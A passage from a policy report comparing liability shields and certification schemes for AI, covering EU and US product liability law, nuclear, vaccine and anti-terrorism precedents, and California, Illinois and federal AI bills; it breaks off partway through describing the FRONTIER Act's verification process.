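Premarket approval also bars the maker from changing the design, software or label in ways that affect safety or effectiveness unless the FDA agrees. This restriction suits a catheter better than an AI product that its developer wants to improve every month. The FDA has tried to ease the problem with guidance on predetermined change control plans, which it finalised in December 2024 and updated in August 2025. Under these plans, a maker sets out future changes to its AI software in advance. The maker has to foresee the changes, which is easier for retraining on new scans than for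 replacing the model.

### Are chatbots products?

The navigation device is a physical machine with software inside, so product liability law clearly applies to it. Whether that law covers software sold on its own is less clear, because American product law developed around tangible goods. In 2020 a federal appeals court held that a risk score used by New Jersey judges in bail decisions was not a product under that state's law. If a system is not a product, a presumption for compliant products does not help its developer, and the injured person has to prove carelessness or find another legal theory.

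The best-known ruling on a chatbot, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, went the other way. A mother sued after her 14-year-old son, who had spent months talking to characters on the Character.AI app, died by suicide. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss most of the case. She treated the app as a product for claims about design defects, such as missing age checks, but not for claims about the ideas or expressions in its conversations. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed the ruling, and it does not bind other judges.

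The judge's distinction is hard to apply. A missing age check is a design defect in the ordinary sense, but if a model encourages self-harm because of how its developer trained it, a lawyer could call that either a design defect or harmful words.

The *Garcia* ruling depended on whether the app was a product and whether its output was protected speech, not on whether the company had met a safety standard. The state presumptions would have helped the company little. The one in Texas, for example, requires a mandatory federal standard that governs the risk, and no such standard covers how a chatbot should respond to a suicidal teenager. An AI company could still show a jury an ISO/IEC 42001 or AIUC-1 certificate as evidence of care, though the jury would want to know what the certifier had tested.

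### The EU's presumption of conformity

The presumption in European law differs from the Texas rule. The EU's AI Act sets requirements for high-risk AI systems on matters such as risk management, accuracy and human oversight, and European standards bodies write detailed technical standards to match. If a maker follows one of these harmonised standards, and the European Commission has published a reference to it in the EU's *Official Journal*, regulators presume that the system meets the requirements the standard covers.

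The presumption helps the maker get its system onto the market and deal with inspectors, but it gives no immunity when an injured person sues. If the patient had her operation in Vienna, the maker could still have to pay her even if it showed that it had followed every harmonised standard.

The standards bodies CEN and CENELEC also missed the Commission's April 2025 deadline for delivering the standards. A maker may follow a draft voluntarily, but it brings no presumption of conformity until its reference appears in the *Official Journal*. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not bring the presumption by itself either.

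### The new Product Liability Directive

The patient in Vienna would rely on the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), which replaces the product liability rules of 1985. It covers products that makers place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, a date the EU corrected by one day in May 2026. The directive defines software as a product, while American judges are still working out whether it is one. A recital, part of the explanatory text at the start, names AI developers as manufacturers, according to DataGuidance's *EU*. The directive excludes free and open-source software that nobody develops or supplies commercially.

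The patient has to prove that the device was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but she does not have to prove fault. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The court must consider, among other things, safety requirements and any ability of the product to keep learning after sale.

Proving a defect inside an AI model could be impossible for a patient, so the directive helps her in several ways. Once she has presented enough to make her claim plausible, the court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. Judges then have to presume that the product was defective if:

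- the maker fails to disclose the evidence;
- the patient shows that the product broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm;
- the patient shows that an obvious malfunction caused the damage in normal use.

If the claimant still faces excessive difficulty in proving a defect or a causal link because the technology is complex, but can show that it is likely, the court must presume it. The maker can rebut any of these presumptions.

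Mondaq's *Defective by design* traces the idea to earlier cases. In 2015 the EU's Court of Justice held that a pacemaker from a group with an abnormally high failure rate could count as defective without proof that that particular device was faulty. That reasoning should suit AI, because thousands of hospitals may run identical copies of one model.

Compliance therefore matters in Europe mainly because a maker that cannot show it is in a weaker position in court. Once the AI Act's requirements apply to its product, a maker that broke them could face a presumption that the product was defective. A maker that met them avoids that presumption and has a good argument that the product was as safe as people were entitled to expect, but the patient can still prove her case in another way. She could also ask to see the audit files behind a certificate.

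The maker has a few defences, and they work badly for a compliant AI company:

- *The law required the defect.* The maker escapes if the defect exists because the product complied with legal requirements. This would help if a regulation had dictated the faulty feature. A harmonised standard is voluntary, and the AI Act does not tell anyone to display an instrument in the wrong place.
- *The defect appeared later.* A maker of ordinary goods can escape if the defect probably did not exist when it sold the product. The directive removes this defence for software, updates and missing safety updates that are within the maker's control.
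- *Nobody could have known.* The maker escapes if the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The test is objective, so a company that ran the required tests and found nothing would still lose if a better test existed.

Neither a contract nor national law can limit the maker's liability to the patient, and member states generally may not adopt rules stricter or looser than the directive's. This makes the proposed bargain of legal protection in exchange for a certificate very difficult in Europe. A national parliament that capped these claims against certified AI developers would break EU law, so the EU itself would have to change the rules.

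Companies can still divide the cost among themselves. If the AI came from another developer as a component, the patient can sue both companies, and whichever pays can try to recover the money from the other. One provision of the directive amounts to a small advance indemnity. A manufacturer that builds in software from a small company can agree by contract not to seek repayment from that company if the software is defective, and the directive makes that waiver binding. The patient's rights stay the same, but the manufacturer cannot pass the cost on to the small supplier, which does not need a certificate to get this protection.

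The directive will affect other small companies more directly, because it treats anyone who puts their own name on a product as its manufacturer, including a business that sells an AI agent built on someone else's model. Alex Januschewsky, an Austrian communications consultant who is about to release an app built with AI coding tools, argues that the directive matters more than the AI Act to small firms that make their own software (Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*).

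### Late laws and lost money

A directive takes effect through national legislation, which Austria had not yet passed. The government's draft law was open for comment until November 12, but on December 4, five days before the new rules were due to apply, Januschewsky reported that it had still not put a bill before parliament. Because an individual generally cannot enforce a directive directly against a private company, the patient in Vienna would have to sue under the old law until Austria acts. Judges would interpret that law in line with the directive as far as the law's wording allowed.

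The directive also leaves out purely financial losses, which matter a great deal for AI agents. It compensates individuals for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to private property and the loss of personal data. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out that a company selling an agent under its own brand is liable without fault for injuries, but not for money the agent loses. The article gives the example of JPMorgan, which leaves such losses with its customers. The retailer that lost $2 million to a manipulated refund agent could not claim under the directive, both because it is a business and because it lost only money. It would have to rely on its contract with the startup or prove fault under national law.

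The Commission had proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make fault easier to prove in such cases, but withdrew it. Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament, discussed the gaps this left in European law in an interview with Jahangir (2026), *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*. One difficulty is deciding who is responsible when several companies have contributed to an AI system. In October 2026, members of the parliament disagreed about whether to bring back liability rules for AI, and the centrist parties that support the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, were divided, according to Stanciuc (2026), *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*.

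## Earlier laws that protected industries from liability

Congress has limited or removed an industry's liability several times because companies or their insurers would not go ahead otherwise. The clearest cases are nuclear power, vaccines and anti-terrorism technology. Since 2018 some states have also given companies a defence against lawsuits over data breaches.

These laws test the third step of the proposed chain, in which lawmakers ask for a certificate in return for protection. Reactor operators and vaccine makers already needed federal licences when they asked for liability protection, so the protection cannot have led to the licensing requirements. Only the anti-terrorism law introduced a new certificate along with the protection.

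### Nuclear power

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 allowed private companies to own nuclear reactors if they got a licence from the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC). During the hearings on the law, Francis McCune, who ran General Electric's atomic products division, warned that a major accident could cost more than any contractor or insurer was worth. Insurers responded by forming three pools, which together offered about $60 million of cover for each plant, while no other American industry had ever been able to buy more than $15 million.

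An AEC study in March 1957 suggested that $60 million might be far too little. It estimated that if a reactor about 30 miles from a major city released half of its radioactive material, the accident could, in the worst conditions, kill 3,400 people and cause about $7 billion of property damage. The few experts willing to estimate the chance of a major release put it between one in 100,000 and one in a billion per reactor per year, figures the study described as little more than guesses.

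Consolidated Edison, a New York utility, had already said it would build its reactor but not load the fuel until somebody solved the insurance problem. McCune told Congress that General Electric would stop work on a plant in Illinois if no law passed that session.

Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act that September. Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues (2021), in *The Price-Anderson Act*, a report prepared for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), write that the law was meant to make sure victims of a major accident could get paid and to stop the fear of enormous claims from keeping companies out of the industry. Each operator had to buy the $60 million of private insurance, the government promised to pay the next $500 million, and the act capped total liability for one accident at $560 million. A congressional staff member had suggested $500 million because it was halfway between zero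 and a billion. The cover applied to anyone found liable, including the firms that designed a reactor or supplied its parts.

Congress provided for the licensing of private nuclear reactors in 1954, three years before the Price-Anderson Act limited the industry's liability for accidents. The industry's demand for that protection gave Congress a chance to tighten licensing. In 1956 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) had let a group of utilities start building an experimental reactor in Michigan despite doubts among its own safety advisers, whose report it did not release for months. Senator Clinton Anderson, who co-sponsored the indemnity bill, added requirements that the advisory committee become permanent, that its reports be published, and that the AEC hold a public hearing on each reactor. The AEC disliked all three requirements but accepted them to get the indemnity. Chet Holifield, a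 congressman from California, also wanted to bar the AEC from licensing any reactor the committee had advised against, but the House rejected the idea.

The Atomic Energy Commission had no general safety standards for reactors at the time. Designs varied so much that its staff judged each one separately, so operators could get a licence and liability protection without settled standards.

In 1975 Congress began to replace the government's money with the industry's. If an accident costs more than the operator's insurance can pay, every owner of a large reactor must contribute a share, called a retrospective premium because it is due only after an accident. When the 80th large reactor got its licence in November 1982, these promised contributions and private insurance together covered the whole $560 million, which effectively ended government indemnity for large reactors.

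| | 1957 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Private insurance | $60 million per reactor | $500 million per site |
| Next layer | $500 million from the government | About $15.8 billion from all reactor owners |
| Most that anyone must pay for one accident | $560 million | About $16.3 billion |

The 2025 figures come from Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) and assume owners paying up to $165.9 million per reactor for 95 reactors, including a 5% surcharge. One of the 95 has closed but still takes part, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. The country had 94 licensed reactors in August 2026, according to Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Energy* (2026), so the total should have changed little. No owner has to pay more than $24.7 million per reactor in a year, so victims of a very large accident could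 wait more than six years for the full amount.

Reactor owners promise to pay retrospective premiums after an accident instead of holding capital in advance, which avoids the capital charge that makes correlated AI losses expensive to insure. The average site paid only about $1.5 million for its private insurance in 2025. A similar pool would be harder to build for AI because there are far fewer large developers than reactors. To match the nuclear total, five developers would each have to promise about $3.3 billion, which Anthropic could afford but a startup could not.

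The largest test so far was the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979. Insurers paid living expenses for evacuated families and lost wages for more than 600 individuals and families. They later settled a class action over economic losses. The total was about $71 million, including $29 million in expenses. The last lawsuit ended in 2003. No American accident has used more than the first layer of insurance.

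Ordinary property and liability policies in the US all exclude nuclear accidents, much as the new ISO forms let insurers exclude generative AI. People living near a reactor can still claim for an accident because the law requires dedicated nuclear insurance. The AI exclusions came with no requirement for dedicated AI insurance.

### Vaccines

Vaccine makers have needed a federal licence since 1902. They began to worry about lawsuits in the 1960s, and in 1974 a federal appeals court upheld a $200,000 award to a baby who caught polio after receiving a live vaccine, holding that the maker, Wyeth, had not given an adequate warning. According to the chronology in *The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978), an official at the Center for Disease Control wrote in a January 1976 memo that liability might drive manufacturers out of business.

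Soon afterwards an army recruit in New Jersey died of swine flu. President Gerald Ford, fearing a repeat of the 1918 pandemic, got $135 million from Congress to vaccinate the whole country. By mid-June insurers were withdrawing cover from the four companies making the vaccine. A plan to insure them apparently depended on other insurers taking the losses above $12.5 million per manufacturer, and those insurers refused. On July 30 the insurance industry said it would not cover the manufacturers on any terms.

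Congress was about to go into recess. Instead of promising to repay the vaccine companies, it let injured people sue the government in the companies' place. Stapleton, a federal judge who later heard one of these cases, explained that Congress did this to encourage companies to supply the vaccine. The government could still try to recover what it paid from a negligent company.

The expected swine flu pandemic never came. The US government vaccinated more than 40 million people and stopped in December 1976, after officials linked the vaccine to Guillain-Barré syndrome, which often causes paralysis and can kill. About 4,000 people filed claims, and the government eventually paid around $90 million.

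The government agreed not to dispute fault with people who had Guillain-Barré syndrome, but they still had to prove that the vaccine had caused it. That was the only question in the case of one man who fell ill 116 days after his injection. People with other illnesses could have a harder case. In a 1982 case before Finesilver, another federal judge, a woman with an inflamed spinal cord argued that the government was liable, and the government denied both liability and any link to the vaccine. Making the government the defendant solved the manufacturers' problem but did little to settle disputes about cause, which are likely to be just as hard with AI.

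A broader version of the problem returned in the 1980s, when parents sued over a whooping cough vaccine and manufacturers began to leave the market. The last American company making the combined vaccine for diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough estimated that its potential liability was 200 times its annual sales. Congress responded with the National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act of 1986, which works in four steps:

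1. The injured person claims against the government in a special court before suing the manufacturer.
2. An official table lists injuries for each vaccine and how soon they should appear. If the injury fits the table, the court presumes that the vaccine caused it, and the claimant never has to prove fault.
3. The scheme pays medical costs and lost earnings, up to $250,000 for pain and suffering, and $250,000 for a death.
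4. A claimant who is unhappy with the result can still sue the manufacturer, but not over the vaccine's design. The manufacturer can also lose some of its protection if it committed fraud or withheld information from the FDA.

A tax of 75 cents on each vaccine dose, for each disease it prevents, funds the payments. About one person in a million suffers a serious injury that warrants compensation, according to Carrier Management (2020). If that is roughly one injury per million doses, the tax raises at least $750,000 per injury.

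The tax works because doses are easy to count and serious injuries are rare, and the table works because doctors know which injuries to expect from each vaccine. Neither condition holds for a general-purpose AI model, although a narrow medical device might come close to meeting them. One AI bill nevertheless includes an exception taken from vaccine law.

The FDA was already licensing vaccines when Congress passed the 1976 and 1986 laws. Both tied liability protection to the FDA's decisions rather than creating a new certificate.

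### Anti-terrorism technology

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, companies that made scanners, sensors and other security products feared ruinous lawsuits if a product failed to stop a future attack. Congress responded by passing the SAFETY Act as part of the 2002 law that created the Department of Homeland Security (DHS).

The legal test considers the seller's need for protection as well as the technology itself. The criteria reproduced in the Department of Homeland Security's *Safety Act Legislation* (2002) include whether the technology works, whether it is ready to use, whether the seller faces "extraordinarily large or extraordinarily unquantifiable" liability, and whether the seller is substantially likely not to deploy the technology without the protection.

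Suppose a company with $200 million in assets makes a scanner that detects explosives at stadium entrances. It could get protection in these steps:

1. *Application.* The company sends DHS evidence that the scanner works. If the scanner is promising but needs more proof, DHS can give it a temporary status, typically for three years, that covers only specified tests.
2. *Insurance.* DHS decides how much liability insurance the company must carry, say $50 million. It cannot demand so much that the premiums would unreasonably distort the scanner's price. The policy must also protect others in the supply chain, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2009).
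3. *Designation.* For a term of usually five years, the company's liability for a terrorist attack cannot exceed the insurance that DHS required. Victims have to sue in federal court and cannot win punitive damages. Their awards also shrink by whatever they receive from other sources, as the Department of Homeland Security explains.
4. *Certification.* DHS examines the scanner more closely, and the company gains what lawyers call the government contractor defence. The Supreme Court recognised this defence in 1988 for suppliers of military equipment. Certification creates a rebuttable presumption that the defence applies, according to the Federal Register (2007), and a victim can overcome it only by showing that the company acted fraudulently or with wilful misconduct when it applied.

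The Department of Homeland Security requires more evidence for certification than for designation. One of its information sheets describes the standard for designation as proven effectiveness, and the standard for certification as consistently proven effectiveness that will probably last.

Under DHS's interpretation, victims can sue only the seller over the scanner's failure, according to PSPA's *Safety Act Designation*. They cannot sue the stadium or the companies that supplied parts over that failure, but they can still sue the stadium for its own negligence.

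If an attack caused $400 million of harm and a court would otherwise have held the company liable for all of it, the loss would fall like this:

| Who bears the loss | No protection | Designation | Certification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurer | $50 million | $50 million | $0 |
| Company | $200 million | $0 | $0 |
| Victims | $150 million | $350 million | $400 million |

The victims might get money from their own insurers or a public fund, but the act provides none. Like any liability cap, designation is worth little to a company with few assets.

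Companies can sell scanners without SAFETY Act approval. They apply because they want the liability protection, and perhaps because buyers like to see the approval, so this law follows the proposed chain more closely than the others. It shows that companies will voluntarily submit to government review if the reward is large enough.

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) was slow to approve companies for liability protection under the SAFETY Act. By the end of February 2004, it had received 18 full applications and 90 preliminary ones, and had approved none of the full ones, according to American City & County's *Anti-Terrorism Contractors Get Liability Relief*. DHS did not issue its final rules until 2006. An article published by the Federal Bar Association (2008) called the department's record uneven at best. DHS has since approved hundreds of products and services, including security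 arrangements at sports stadiums.

How courts would apply the protection remains uncertain. No court had tested it by December 2015, according to Inside Government Contracts' *OSAI Issues Guidance on the Government Contractor Defense for Certified Anti-Terror Technologies* (2015). The best opportunity to test it came after a gunman killed dozens of people at a Las Vegas concert in 2017. MGM Resorts, which owned the site, asked federal courts to rule that the act protected it because DHS had approved its security contractor's services. MGM settled with the victims for up to $800 million before any judge ruled on the question.

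The act also applies only to terrorism, which is rare, so it costs victims nothing in most years. A liability shield for certified AI systems would apply to everyday errors in hospitals, banks and shops, so victims would start to lose money almost at once.

### Cybersecurity

Ohio's Data Protection Act, which took effect on November 2, 2018, was the first state law to give companies with good security a defence in court, according to Vorys' *Ohio Enacts Cybersecurity Safe Harbor Law for Data Breach Litigation*. The legislature wanted to encourage companies to improve their security voluntarily. Insurers had not refused to cover data breaches, and no industry had threatened to stop work.

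Under the Ohio Revised Code's *Safe harbor requirements* (2018), a company qualifies for the safe harbor if it creates and follows a written security programme that "reasonably conforms" to a recognised framework. These include frameworks from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the Center for Internet Security, according to the Ohio law firm Buckingham, Doolittle & Burroughs (2018). The Goering Center's *Ohio's new data protection act* (2019) explains that businesses can also rely on certain federal laws on health and financial data, or on the payment-card industry's standard.

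If hackers steal customer records from an Ohio retailer and the customers sue for negligence, the retailer can defeat the claim by proving that it had a suitable cybersecurity programme and followed it. According to KMK Law's *Ohio's Data Protection Act*, this defence does not apply to claims for breach of contract or under a consumer statute, although the same evidence may still help.

Vorys points out that many of the frameworks, including NIST's, have no standard certification process, so the retailer could struggle to prove that its programme matched the framework. It would probably need an expert witness to argue this, and the customers could hire another to disagree. The retailer would also have to disclose how its security worked and where it had failed, even though its lawyers might prefer to keep the investigation confidential.

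Eight years after the law took effect, court decisions that depend on the defence are hard to find. Companies may rarely use it, or it may help them negotiate cheaper settlements, which usually stay private. There is no good public evidence that the defence has reduced what companies pay or made their customers' data safer.

Utah and Iowa have since passed similar laws, while Connecticut's version protects companies only from punitive damages. A 2025 Texas law does the same for businesses with fewer than 250 employees, and the smallest of them need little more than password rules and staff training to qualify.

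These laws attached a legal defence to existing voluntary frameworks, without creating a certificate or certifying body. A court still judges the company's security after a breach. Copying this model for AI would give developers some protection without requiring approval before release.

### What the federal laws have in common

| | What companies needed before the law | Did the law create a new check? | Who pays victims |
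|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | A federal licence | No, but it made the licence review more public | Private insurers, then all reactor owners |
| Vaccines | A federal licence | No | The government, and later a fund financed by a tax on vaccines |
| Anti-terrorism technology | No special approval | Yes | The seller's insurer, up to the required amount |
| Cybersecurity in Ohio | No special approval | No | Nobody, if the defence succeeds |

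Each of the three federal laws protects a defined product. The NRC licenses a particular reactor on a particular site, the FDA licenses a vaccine made in a particular way, and DHS approves a particular technology. The definition becomes a problem when products change. In its final rule, the Department of Homeland Security (2006) had to deal separately with technologies that sellers significantly modify after approval. An AI developer might make such a change every few weeks.

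In all three cases, a public body judges the product, and its staff gain nothing from approving it. A private AI certifier that depends on fees from the companies it certifies would have weaker reasons to be strict.

The federal laws also leave victims with some source of compensation. The weakest is under the SAFETY Act, which limits compensation to the seller's required insurance, and certification under the Act can remove even that. If a safe harbor protected certified AI developers without providing another source of compensation, the patient who had a stroke because of a faulty surgical device would be worse off than someone injured by a reactor or a childhood vaccine.

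### Criticisms

Opponents of the Price-Anderson Act call it an unjustified subsidy that distorts energy markets, because reactor owners do not face the full cost of a major accident. Supporters answer that the act guarantees victims a source of money that ordinary lawsuits might not provide, or might provide more slowly. The Congressional Research Service reports both views but does not estimate the subsidy's value.

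Figures from 1957 show why government indemnity for nuclear plants is hard to price. Private insurers charged at least $1,000 a year for each extra $1 million of cover. At that rate, the government's $500 million of cover would have cost a plant at least $500,000 a year, if anyone had been willing to sell it. The government charged $30 a year for each thousand kilowatts of heat that a reactor could produce, or about $24,000 for the plant in Illinois, a discount of more than 95% from the private price.

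An accident that used the government's whole $500 million indemnity would have cost it only $5,000 a year on average, even at the experts' most pessimistic estimate of one chance in 100,000 a year. By that measure the operator overpaid for the indemnity. Private insurers charged more mainly because they needed capital and did not trust the estimate.

The cap shifted a further cost to victims. After a $7 billion accident, they would have lost about $6.4 billion unless Congress voted more money. Given the estimated chances of such an accident, their expected loss was about $64,000 a year per reactor at the pessimistic estimate and $6 at the optimistic one. Estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe vary at least as widely, so the value of a cap on AI liability would be just as uncertain.

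Today's cap is much higher but could still be too low. Arceneaux and colleagues collected estimates of what the most severe accident at various American plants would cost the surrounding area, which ranged from about $6 billion to $57 billion. At the top of that range, compensation would be about $40 billion less than the damage. The same report puts the damage from the 2011 Fukushima disaster, which involved three reactors, at more than $200 billion. If damage exceeds the cap, the law commits Congress to consider further help but does not specify where the money would come from.

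Holifield raised a different objection in 1956, arguing that protection would let companies take undue risks with public safety. In nuclear power, this danger is reduced because a careless operator also risks destroying its own plant. Cleaning up Three Mile Island cost about $973 million, almost 14 times what insurers paid in claims and legal costs. A software company whose model injures people can withdraw or correct the model and keep its offices, computers and staff, so a shield from lawsuits would remove a larger share of its incentive to be careful.

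Temporary protection can also become permanent. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 as a ten-year measure to help the new nuclear industry, and has extended it repeatedly, most recently in 2024. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission can now give new reactors this protection until the end of 2065.

A government compensation scheme helps victims only if it pays their claims. People injured by a Covid vaccine in 2020 generally could not sue the manufacturer, and had to use a separate federal scheme instead of the one for childhood vaccines. Carrier Management (2020) reported that this scheme had four employees and seldom paid. Officials decided claims in secret, claimants could not appeal to a judge, and the payment for most deaths could not exceed $370,376.

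## AI laws and bills that link verification to legal protection

A 2025 California bill would have protected AI developers from lawsuits if a private body had certified their models. The version that became law in September 2026 provides for the private bodies, but its official digest mentions no protection for developers. Illinois enacted outside audits without legal protection for developers. The main federal bill would do the same, though it would give the verifiers immunity.

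These laws and bills rely on audits, disclosure, or independent verification organizations (IVOs), private bodies that a government licenses or designates to assess AI developers or systems.

| Law or bill | Who or what the check covers | Who checks | When | Legal protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813, March 2025 | Any AI model or application whose developer wants a certificate | A private body that the attorney general designates | Before the injury, since the certificate must be valid when it happens | Affirmative defence |
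| California SB 813, after the April 2025 hearing | The same | The same | The same | Rebuttable presumption of care, for developers only |
| California SB 813, enacted September 2026 | AI systems and models | IVOs that a state agency designates | No schedule for developers | None in the digest |
| Illinois SB 3444 (replaced) | Developers of the most advanced models | Nobody outside the company | The developer publishes safety reports | Immunity for mass harm |
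| Illinois SB 315 (enacted) | Large developers | An independent auditor | Every year from 2028 | None |
| Federal FRONTIER Act (bill) | Large developers | An independent auditor | Every year | None |
| The same bill | Very large developers | A licensed IVO, as well as the yearly auditor | At least every six months | Immunity for the IVO |
| Federal RISE Act (bill) | AI products that professionals use | Nobody outside the company | The developer publishes documents and updates them | Immunity for the developer |

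### California's SB 813

Senator Jerry McNerney's bill offered developers the most legal protection when it first reached a committee. Under that version, described in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations* (2025), the analysis for its April 29 hearing, the attorney general would designate private certifiers, called multistakeholder regulatory organizations (MROs), for three years at a time. A developer could ask an MRO to certify a model or application. If someone later sued over an injury or property damage, the certificate would defeat the claim unless the defendant had engaged in intentional misconduct.

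The protection extended beyond the developer. The committee's staff imagined a company that buys certified driving software, notices serious safety problems with it, and puts the cars on the road anyway. If one killed a pedestrian, the family could sue neither the company nor the developer. The bill provided only for the attorney general to revoke the MRO's designation, which would not help the family. A coalition of advocacy groups, including TechEquity, added that the protection would continue even while the MRO was moving to withdraw the certificate.

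Unlike the Texas presumption that protected Honda, the defence also did not depend on what the certifier had tested. The certificate only had to be valid on the day of the injury. An MRO could design its plan for one part of the market and still certify products in another. A certifier that specialised in chatbots could therefore have certified the sinus navigation device, and the patient who had a stroke would have lost the case.

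The bill then went through several versions:

1. *March 2025.* The certificate was an affirmative defence for anyone sued over the certified system.
2. *After the April hearing.* McNerney agreed to replace the defence with a rebuttable presumption that the developer had taken due care.
3. *The rewrite.* A new state commission took the attorney general's place, IVOs replaced the MROs, and the presumption disappeared.
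4. *Later drafts.* The commission would set standards for AI auditors, and for a time the bill would take effect only if the legislature also passed AB 1405, a bill to enrol such auditors with the state.
5. *September 9, 2026.* The bill became law as Chapter 179, with an existing body, the Government Operations Agency, in charge.

According to the official digest of SB 813, the agency has until January 1, 2028 to take the required steps towards selecting and regulating IVOs. It must also convene working groups on standards and report their findings to the legislature. Each IVO must report every year, starting at least 12 months after its designation. The digest lists duties for the agency and the IVOs but none for developers, so hiring an IVO is apparently voluntary. The value of an IVO's approval to a developer depends on how much weight customers, insurers and juries give it.

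The shield had little support. The committee's list of supporters contains one organisation, Fathom, and 21 individuals. Fathom sponsored the bill, hoped to become an MRO itself and estimated that only a handful of bodies would qualify. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and Chamber of Progress, which represent businesses that might have used the defence, opposed the bill, as did the plaintiffs' lawyers. The Chamber of Commerce thought that terms such as "heightened care" were too vague and that the attorney general lacked the necessary technical expertise. TechNet wanted the state to build on existing standards bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization.

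The list of supporters includes no insurer, investor or AI developer. If demands from investors and insurers were driving certification, this hearing would have been a natural place for those groups to say so. They may have lobbied in private, but the public push came from an organization that wants to be a certifier.

The committee objected in its own analysis that a certified developer would have little economic reason to look for new dangers beyond the certificate's minimum requirements, and that a company using certified software would be better off not investigating. It also doubted that developers needed the shield as a reward, since the trust of customers and government buyers might be reason enough to seek a certificate.

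By the time the presumption was removed, it gave developers very little protection. A court could set it aside once the injured person introduced admissible evidence against it, which anyone suing for negligence needs anyway. A presumption of due care also does not defend against a product liability claim that does not depend on carelessness. The Texas presumption was far stronger. The best explanation for McNerney dropping his is probably that opponents still called it a liability shield, even though developers could hardly use it.

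### Two bills in Illinois

Illinois considered a more valuable liability shield that did not require independent confirmation that developers' safety reports were accurate. Senate Bill 3444 would have protected developers of the most advanced models from liability for mass harm, meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in property damage. To qualify, a developer had to publish the reports and must not have caused the harm intentionally or recklessly.

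Under a rule of this kind, a developer can owe less once the damage crosses the threshold. Suppose a developer has $2 billion in assets and $300 million of insurance, and its carelessness lets a model cause $900 million of property damage. The developer pays the whole amount, but if the damage reaches $1.1 billion, it pays nothing. The developer therefore gains most from the shield in the accidents that hurt the most people.

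For investors this is close to ideal, because it would have removed the rare enormous loss that makes cover so expensive.

OpenAI supported the bill and later withdrew its support, and Anthropic opposed it. Both companies face similar lawsuits and have had trouble buying enough insurance, so being hard to insure does not by itself determine whether a developer will ask for legal protection. The bill also departs from the proposed chain at a different step from California's. Here a developer did ask for protection, but legislators proposed requiring publication in return, which costs far less than certification.

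Illinois enacted SB 315 instead. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers (companies that train the most advanced models), starting in 2028. Because the audits are compulsory, the state did not need to offer developers a reward for accepting them.

*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, also found that across the states the strictest proposals failed, and the ones that became law were modest and close to what the industry already did. A developer that already publishes a safety policy and pays outside testers loses little when a state requires both, and has less reason to demand something in return.

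### Protection without an outside verifier

Other proposals and laws also protect companies that meet a condition, but with one exception they involve no certificate.

The federal RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, would give developers immunity from lawsuits over errors made by AI products that licensed professionals such as doctors, lawyers and engineers use. To qualify, a developer would have to publish and keep up to date a model card, which describes how the model works and where it fails, and the specification that governs the model's behaviour. The immunity would not cover recklessness or wilful misconduct. Congress has not passed the bill.

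In the sinus surgery case, the RISE Act would leave the patient to sue the surgeon or the hospital. The theory is that a trained professional who knows the product's limits is well placed to catch its mistakes. That is plausible for a lawyer checking a draft contract overnight, but less so for a surgeon mid-operation whose screen shows an instrument several millimetres from its true position.

Texas and Colorado wrote defences into their general AI laws, but companies use these against claims by the state, and they do little to protect a company when an injured person sues. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, bans certain intentional uses of AI, and only the attorney general can enforce it. A company has a defence if it discovers its own violation, for instance through testing, and otherwise follows NIST's AI risk framework or a similar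 one.

Colorado's 2024 act addressed discrimination by AI systems that help make important decisions, such as who gets a job or a loan. The legislature postponed its start from February to June 2026. As passed, the act gave a company that met its duties a presumption of reasonable care in a suit by the attorney general. A company that found and fixed a violation also had a defence if it followed NIST's framework or ISO/IEC 42001. This gives the ISO standard some legal weight that it lacks in an injury suit, although a company can use the defence without being certified.

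The exception is Ohio's House Bill 628, which would link independent verification to protection in court. California started with the same combination but dropped it. Ohio's earlier safe harbor for data breaches did not require a verifier.

### The FRONTIER Act

The federal bill that goes furthest on verification is the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it on July 23, 2026 with five cosponsors, among them Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Its duties increase with the size of the company:

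| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations | Publish a report on each new model and report serious safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Also had more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years | Publish and follow a safety framework, register every year, and hire an outside auditor every year |
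| Very large | Also had more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years | Keep a licensed IVO engaged at all times |

Each tier includes the duties of the tiers below it. A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, could raise these thresholds but not lower them. If developers learned to build dangerous models with less computing power, Congress would have to change the law to cover those models.

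The yearly auditor examines whether the company has followed its own safety framework, while the IVO judges whether the framework and the company's safeguards are good enough. A company with a weak framework could therefore pass the audit every year and still get a bad report from the IVO.

The IVO's work follows a fixed sequence in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026):

1. *Licence.* The IVO shows the Under Secretary that it is independent of the AI industry and submits a plan with the tests and methods it will use.
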